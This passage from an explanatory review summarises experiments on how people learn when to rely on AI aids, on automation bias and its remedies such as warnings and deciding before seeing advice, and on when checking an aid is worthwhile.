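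Many real people don't learn that way. The researchers had 150 online workers answer questions about short Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers practised on nine examples chosen by the algorithm. After each example, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples that marked the limits of the region. They also wrote down a rule. Only 25 of the 50 wrote rules that named the right topics. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad, such as that the AI is good at questions about people.

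In the test, these workers could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. They scored 58 out of 100 on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. An untaught group also scored 58, but those workers could see the AI's answer before deciding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching. A fairer comparison is with 50 workers who also couldn't see the AI's answers and who learned from examples with only the influential words highlighted. They scored 53, about two standard errors lower, and only 14 of them worked out the right rules.

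The workers who wrote accurate rules scored 63, and those who didn't scored 54. Learning the right rule probably helped, but careful readers would tend both to write better rules and to answer more questions correctly. Half of the group missed the pattern even though the AI's errors followed topics perfectly, which is discouraging because real errors are rarely so regular.

### Writing the rules for the user

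The obvious remedy is to tell people the rule instead of hoping they find it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a system that finds the regions and describes them in plain English (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*).

The system needs a set of cases with known answers and, for each case, the AI's answer, a person's unaided answer, and a record of whether someone working with the AI relied on it. A program turns each case into a list of numbers, giving similar pictures or texts similar lists. The algorithm then searches for a centre and a radius that define a region where one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent as many errors as possible. It rejects regions that are very small or very large, or whose cases don't mostly call for the same choice. The AI's answer can also help define a region, so a rule could apply only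 when the AI reports that something is absent.

A language model then looks at some cases from inside the region and some from outside, and writes a short description of the region. The system tests the description by finding the outside case that fits it best and the inside case that fits it worst, then has the language model revise it with these cases added. In one example, the region consisted of pictures of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The system found a counterexample, a busy city street at night, and later descriptions specified an uncongested highway.

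Users learn the regions one at a time. For each one, they judge a case with the AI's help, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description, the rule, and the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region. They can also browse other cases from the region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tried this on two tasks, with about 50 online workers in each group. In one, workers judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

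| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, rule shown on each case that it covers | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, lessons and rules on each case | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without lessons, a significant difference (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). This result also looks like complementary performance. With the lessons, people pressed the "use AI" button on 26% of the pictures, up from 17% without them, and took about two seconds less per picture.

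It is less clear that the regions and descriptions produced the gain. Another group practiced with feedback but without the descriptions, on regions from an older algorithm, and got 80.4% right. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this was not significantly better than the score of people who had no lessons. But it wasn't clearly worse than the score with the full lessons, since the difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.9. Practice with feedback may have produced much of the gain.

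The algorithm was also poor at finding an aid's true weak spots. When the researchers planted regions of error in the road pictures, the regions it found matched the true ones with a score of only 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On exam questions, it scored 0.17. A rule that partly overlaps with the real pattern can still be useful, but these descriptions are not a reliable guide to exactly where an aid fails.

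On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. People alone were 20 points less accurate than the AI, so there were probably few kinds of question on which ignoring it helped, and therefore little to teach. The researchers add that GPT-3.5 often wrote in its explanations that it couldn't answer, so people already knew when to think for themselves. Showing people a rule beside the questions it covered, without any lessons, seemed to make them slower and less accurate, though the 5-point drop in accuracy was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.10).

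### Pointing out weak spots case by case

When a warning appears on the case itself, users don't have to remember a rule or recognise when it applies. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such warnings in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, with 225 online workers and three tasks: fake hotel reviews, satellite images and birds. On each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 used a simulated AI, and 25 used the AI with warnings on cases from groups it handled badly.

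Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. When the cases were birds, for example, one weak group was two kinds of wren and the other was two kinds of woodpecker. A warning might state that the AI was only 20% accurate on this type of case. The warnings were true because the researchers controlled the AI's answers, whereas an algorithm's guesses about where a real aid fails might be wrong.

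On reviews and birds, people who had the AI and warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. But their overall accuracy on each task was not significantly higher than that of people who had the AI without warnings. On satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, the three groups did equally well.

Warnings helped most clearly with woodpeckers. The AI's wrong names made people less accurate than those who had no AI, and the warnings brought their accuracy back up. People could already tell the woodpeckers apart, so they only needed a reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

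On reviews, the warnings had no detectable effect on the weak cases. This is odd, because users could have acted on the warnings without any skill at spotting fakes. A review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary cases and reversed its answer whenever a warning appeared would have got 26 of the 30 right (87%), compared with 22 for the AI alone. People seem to treat "20% accurate" as a reason to decide for themselves, which doesn't help much when they can hardly do better than chance.

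The benefit on reviews came mainly from the cases without a warning, where people who were given warnings on other cases relied on the AI more. Seeing warnings on some cases may have made them more confident in the AI on the rest. That confidence was justified here, because the AI was right on 95% of the cases without a warning. But if developers have found only half of an aid's weak spots, the same effect would encourage users to accept its mistakes in the other half.

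### When knowing about errors makes people less careful

In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) found that people who learned how their aids went wrong made worse decisions than people who didn't. Eighty online workers, 20 in each of four groups, decided where to send food and a generator in a city after a storm. One AI agent recommended a place for the food and another did so for the generator. Each agent also supplied a map that combined flooding with areas closed to traffic. Each agent was right half the time.

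For half of the participants, the two agents sometimes produced conflicting maps from the same information, so a careful person could notice that something was wrong by comparing them. For the rest, the two agents' maps always matched, and both were wrong on six of the 12 tasks. Within each half, only some participants received an explanation of how the agents processed information and made errors.

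When the agents' maps always matched, the explanation made no difference to the quality of decisions (*p* = 0.84). When the maps conflicted, people without the explanation chose significantly better locations on average (*p* < 0.01). They also took longer and looked at more of the maps. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation created an "illusion of understanding", and that people with no explanation for the conflict stayed alert.

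The paper's abstract emphasizes the explanation's benefits more, including less mental effort and improvement over time. People with the explanation improved by about 1.0 point per task, and those without it by about 0.6. But each estimate has a margin of 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the people who started out better may have had less room to improve.

Narayanan and Feigh also report that the explanation made people accept more suggestions without relying on the agents blindly. Their own measures suggest otherwise. They scored the appropriateness of people's reliance as the share of suggestions that people accepted when right or rejected when wrong. For agents that are right half the time, that is

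appropriateness = ½ × (share of right advice accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong advice rejected)

The explanation didn't change this score, although people accepted more advice overall. They must have accepted more right advice and more wrong advice in equal measure, which means they trusted the agents more but got no better at judging when to trust them.

The cover-letter experiment left open whether a lesson makes people careless because it omits the aid's errors. Here the lesson was about errors, and people still checked less. But it described in general how the agents went wrong and didn't tell people which map to believe on a given task. The woodpecker warnings were specific enough to act on, and they helped.

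### What practitioners ask for and what the law requires

All of these experiments used students or online workers, who had no stake in the aid beyond the session. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer, to learn what doctors want to know when they are first introduced to a diagnostic assistant. The study didn't test whether having this information improves their diagnoses.

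It partly inspired the one-page card that Mozannar and colleagues gave to everyone in their experiments. The card describes the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data, and what its developers trained it to do. It also compares the AI's overall accuracy with people's and lists kinds of cases where the AI does unusually well or badly.

Such a list can easily fill up with facts that users can't apply. The card for the traffic-light task gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% on pictures with none. A user who is trying to find out whether a picture contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies. Users would be helped more by knowing how often the AI is right when it reports a light and how often it is right when it reports none.

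Writing onboarding materials can also teach developers what their users need. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai's group reports that preparing an introduction to an assistant for grading prostate cancer changed the team's understanding of those needs.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes some of these wishes legal requirements for high-risk systems, which include many aids used in medicine, hiring and lending. The instructions for such a system must give its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Its makers must also enable the people who oversee it to properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act doesn't set a test of whether overseers have understood. Mozannar and colleagues' card contained much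 of the same information, but people who read it and had no lessons were no more accurate at spotting traffic lights with the AI than without it.

### Do the gains last?

None of these experiments followed people for more than a day after teaching them. The spacecraft students kept up their extra checking throughout a 100-minute test, and the traffic-light lessons had to last for only 20 pictures. A doctor might use a program for months between clear failures, and the hundreds of correct forecasts in between could weaken the lesson. An employer could test whether the lesson lasts by planting a known error every few weeks, as long as someone catches it before it reaches a patient.

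Lessons seem to carry over to new cases of the kind people practised on, but there is little evidence that they carry over to other kinds. Practice with missed alarms didn't help with wrong diagnoses. In Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment, some test questions came from topics that the practice examples hadn't covered. Scores on these questions were 71 for people who had practised and 73 for those who hadn't, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points. That is too little data to rule out a benefit, but there was no obvious reason to expect one, because users can't tell how an AI does on films from knowing that it is bad at football questions.

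An update to the aid can make what users were taught harmful, just as it can with what they learned from experience. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers rerun their analysis after each update and revise the descriptions. Warnings on individual cases are the easiest to replace, since users don't have to unlearn them as they would a memorised rule. Developers can reuse the old cases and people's unaided answers to find new regions, but they need new data on how people rely on the aid, because the earlier lessons will have changed that.

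Either way, developers have to test the new version on enough cases from each group. Estimating an accuracy of around 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 cases, so for an aid with ten weak spots, developers need about 800 test cases from those groups alone every time the aid changes.

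## Why do people who know an aid can err still accept its mistakes?

Many people know without being taught that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness of such mistakes, and many respondents said they checked the AI's output. In experiments, though, people who know that an aid can be wrong still accept much of its wrong advice.

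A doctor who knows how often a program that predicts readmissions is wrong still can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Checking the forecast takes time and usually finds no error. Having already seen the forecast, the doctor may also read the record looking for reasons to agree with it.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999.

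*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

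| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid didn't report | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid gave wrong instructions | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid almost never missed the events it would have failed to report, so those events weren't hard to see. Students with the aid missed 40% of them and followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall than students without it, because it helped them so much on the other 88 events.

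Overestimating the aid's reliability doesn't explain the errors. Students thought it was about 81% reliable in reporting events and 82% reliable in giving correct instructions, when the true figure for both was 94%. However, those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44, which the report's text describes backwards). Doubt may have made them check the aid, or the students who checked may have caught more of its mistakes and so thought less of it.

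### Failing to look, or looking and seeing what the aid saw

Skitka also tested whether people see contrary evidence and dismiss it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in a scenario with 18 versions, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable and had no overall preference for the computer. This suggests the students who used the flight simulator mostly went wrong by not looking at the gauges.

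Whether people check an aid's answer depends partly on how much work checking takes. In five studies with 731 people, explanations of an AI's answers reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem (*AI Watchdog*, 2026). People have little reason to read an explanation if following it takes as long as solving the problem.

But people also accept an aid's mistakes when they can see the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, they saw a rating suggested by what appeared to be an AI system but was simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion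 was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong.

These radiologists had to look at the mammogram to do the task. But unlike a gauge, a mammogram needs interpreting, and someone who has just read that it looks suspicious may find a faint shadow more significant than they otherwise would. Some radiologists may also have seen the right answer but deferred to the machine, which would have been reasonable after ten correct suggestions in a row. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions.

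### Warnings that don't pick out the case

In a second flight experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.3 for the group told they had to check and 3.8 for the group told only that they could. Neither training nor working in pairs reduced omission errors.

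Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, right or wrong. It made no difference, probably because it didn't help them tell which instructions were wrong. It couldn't have helped with omission errors, since the aid displays nothing when it misses an event.

The woodpecker warnings in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment worked better, and they appeared only on the kinds of case that the AI handled badly. With a warning like that, users decide whether to check the case in front of them rather than whether to check every case.

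### Film questions and "I don't know"

A person who neither trusts an aid nor knows the answer can often decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do so when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

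Some of them could also get an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so relying on it couldn't be a sensible use of good advice. In four of the experiments people chose whether to ask for the model's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically.

When no money was at stake, people without the AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. Those with the AI declined between 1% and 6%. They answered more questions but got only 9% right, compared with 28% for people without it. Some of them must therefore have given wrong answers to questions they would have got right without the AI. Their average confidence, measured in one experiment, was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without the AI.

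Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Under the acceptance rule, they should have answered only when they had a better than even chance of being right. The fourth experiment included a reminder of the payments with every question. In that experiment, paid participants with the AI asked for its advice less often than unpaid ones (4.5 times in six, compared with 5.3) and got 16% of answers right instead of 11%. But they declined only 8% of the questions, while paid participants without the AI declined 41%. Those rates imply a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it, compared with no loss for declining every question.

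Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why this happened. People may have trusted the AI, or may have felt that having any answer available made it less risky to commit to one. If they trusted it, their behaviour was less foolish than it looks, because someone who believes an AI is usually right about films should accept its answer. The money made people more careful but gave them no evidence that this AI was wrong almost every time.

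An experiment with advice that is always wrong measures how easily bad advice misleads people, but not whether they would be better off without the aid, because it leaves out the occasions when the advice is right. Suppose that people given right advice would answer 90% of these questions correctly. Based on the unpaid results, an AI that was right more than about 23% of the time would then raise the number of right answers. If wrong answers cost as much as right ones earn, as in the fourth experiment, the AI would have to be right about 39% of the time to help. The 90% is a guess, but it would have to be very far off for a mostly reliable AI to do harm on questions as hard as these.

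### Doctors trained to question AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who were much better prepared. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. In a randomised trial, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the others.

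About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors scored 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the doctors given wrong advice on the other three were right in about 62% of those. So they often reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice, though a fair number of them may never have read it.

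The trial shows that ChatGPT's errors can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but it can't show whether the training helped, because all the doctors had it. It also can't show how much the errors misled them, because no group worked without ChatGPT. On the three altered cases, the trial compared doctors given wrong advice with doctors given correct advice, so part of the gap may come from the correct advice helping one group.

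A later trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make doubtful cases stand out. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each accuracy score was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

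That result fits the idea that people need help with the particular case, but the doctors got the general figure and the traffic lights together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The method may also work less well outside a trial. Researchers planted these errors, and another model could well spot a planted error that it wouldn't have made itself. But different models often fail on the same questions, as they did in the exam by Oran Kelly and colleagues, so the light could be green for a wrong answer.

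### Gains that hide losses

An aid can make people much worse at correcting its mistakes without changing their overall accuracy. If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, and having its help raises people's accuracy by *g* on those cases and lowers it by *l* on the rest, then

change in overall accuracy = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a large example, based on 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions ranged from factual puzzles to whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and the study used their most common answer.

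People working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions, and a Claude Sonnet model working alone was right on 65.3%. In one arrangement, Sonnet gave people up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy barely moved, ending at 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, it dropped from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on those that Sonnet got right it rose by 7.3 percentage points. For every 100 questions, the change in right answers was

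65.3 × 0.073 − 34.7 × 0.161 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8

The suggestions barely changed the total, but people corrected only a little over half as many of Sonnet's errors as before.

In another arrangement, a Gemini model split each question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to people. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People were meant to work on the hard parts, but on one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

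These comparisons are less secure than those in a randomised trial, because Shi and colleagues collected the judgements with and without help in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. They also sorted the questions by what each model answered on its own, which wasn't always what it suggested to people. Still, other details fit the same explanation. On questions about whether a model was lying, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, much less often than if they had picked at random. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Perhaps Sonnet argued best for its top-ranked answer, or perhaps the same features of the question misled both Sonnet and the people.

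The losses matter most when a person's whole job is to catch errors. Without help, people correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's. The suggestions did improve their judgments of the safe plans. But an employer who wants someone to stop unsafe plans would probably not accept that tradeoff, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

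Such losses are harder to detect when the aid is more accurate. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in users' accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of 19 points when it is wrong. Researchers therefore need to report users' accuracy on right and wrong advice separately, and to include enough wrong advice to measure users' accuracy on it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

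If advice affects what people notice, one remedy is to have them decide before they see it. The readmission program could require the doctor to enter a forecast before it displays its own. The doctor would then have to read the record without knowing the program's answer, and any disagreement between the two forecasts would be a sign that the patient needs a second look.

This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such steps reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people explanations of the AI's recommendations. However, people tended to trust and like the system less in the designs they performed better with. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective versions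 as ones that people often found frustrating or cumbersome. The steps also mostly benefited people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, although people who don't enjoy it presumably need the steps most.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which some doctors got the AI's opinion first and others got it as a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI didn't automatically do better than the AI alone.

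People who have already committed to an answer may also keep it when the advice is right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts saw an AI's assessments of teaching videos and could revise their own ratings. They were good at recognising errors the researchers had planted, and agreed with those much less than with correct assessments. But they improved their rating by adopting a correct assessment in only 16% of cases. Some of their ratings must have been right already, so the figure overstates their reluctance to change, but it suggests that deciding first can replace some overreliance with underreliance.

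The most predictable drawback of making a forecast before seeing the program's is the extra time it takes. Suppose that a doctor takes five minutes to make a forecast and that the program is wrong about 5 patients in 100. Forecasting first for all 100 adds 500 minutes. If this helps the doctor catch three more errors, each takes nearly three hours to catch. If the program could flag 20 patients as doubtful in advance, including four of the five it gets wrong, the doctor could forecast first for only those 20, which would add 100 minutes. The doctor would then be most at risk of accepting errors in the program's high-confidence forecasts, because those would not be flagged.

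People's independent judgments are valuable only if someone can tell when to use them. In Shi and colleagues' data, accuracy would have been 78% if the right answer had been chosen whenever either Sonnet or the unaided people had it. The researchers tried to get closer to this by using confidence to choose between people and models in 260 set-ups. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone. Shi and colleagues point to another remedy from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. People then don't have to search for the evidence, but they still draw their own conclusions.

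### When it makes sense not to check

Following a usually reliable aid without checking can be rational, and someone who does so will sometimes accept a mistake that they could have caught. Let *s* be the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *D* the loss it would then prevent, and *k* the cost of checking. If checking never leads the person to reject right advice, it is worthwhile when

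(1 − *p*) × *s* × *D* > *k*

Suppose the program is wrong about 2% of patients, a check catches half of its errors, and each error wastes an hour of staff time. A check then saves 0.6 minutes on average, so it isn't worth making if it takes a doctor two minutes. If each error wastes ten hours, the check saves six minutes on average and is worth making. Real checks also lead people to reject some right advice, so errors would have to waste even more time for checking to be worthwhile.

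Real aids can be this reliable. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of these. In 477, the pathologists were right with the AI's help after being wrong without it. Even if they had followed all 120 wrong predictions, and would otherwise have been right in every one of those cases, they would have gained about four times as many correct diagnoses as they lost.

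A less reliable aid can also be worth having. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when they were correct and increased them by 86.6% when they were incorrect. If those effects hold generally and all errors are equally serious, the alerts reduce the total number of errors when they are correct more than about 60% of the time.

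Some people would perform better if they checked the aid less. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes that people with a highly reliable aid typically perform better than they would alone but worse than the aid, and asks why they don't just follow it. Experiments that plant many errors can make simply following the aid look worse than it is. In Qazi and colleagues' study, doctors got wrong advice on half of their cases. A doctor who has learned from experience that such advice is nearly always right can't be expected to know that a researcher has altered it.

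However, this argument justifies skipping a check only when the effort of checking outweighs the harm that checking is likely to prevent. Many of the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions when the correct reading was on the same screen. They were busy with the joystick and had nothing to gain except course credit, so even a glance may have seemed too much trouble. A pilot with passengers has more at stake and should find the check worth the effort.

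How much checking is worthwhile also depends on whose time and harm are counted. A doctor who skips a check saves time, while the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error. A hospital that employs the doctor to catch the program's mistakes may therefore want more checking than the doctor would choose. If the hospital doesn't allow time for the checks, it can hardly blame the doctor for accepting the forecasts.

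Finally, someone who never checks can't find out that the aid has got worse. The decision not to check depends on *p*, which can change with an update or a new group of patients. Checking a few cases at random would give some protection. A doctor who checked one forecast in 20, and caught every error in those she checked, would find about one mistake per 1,000 patients if the program were wrong 2% of the time, and one per 200 if its error rate rose to 10%. Even at the higher rate, a doctor seeing five patients a day would find only about one mistake every 40 days, so a hospital would do better to pool all its doctors' checks.
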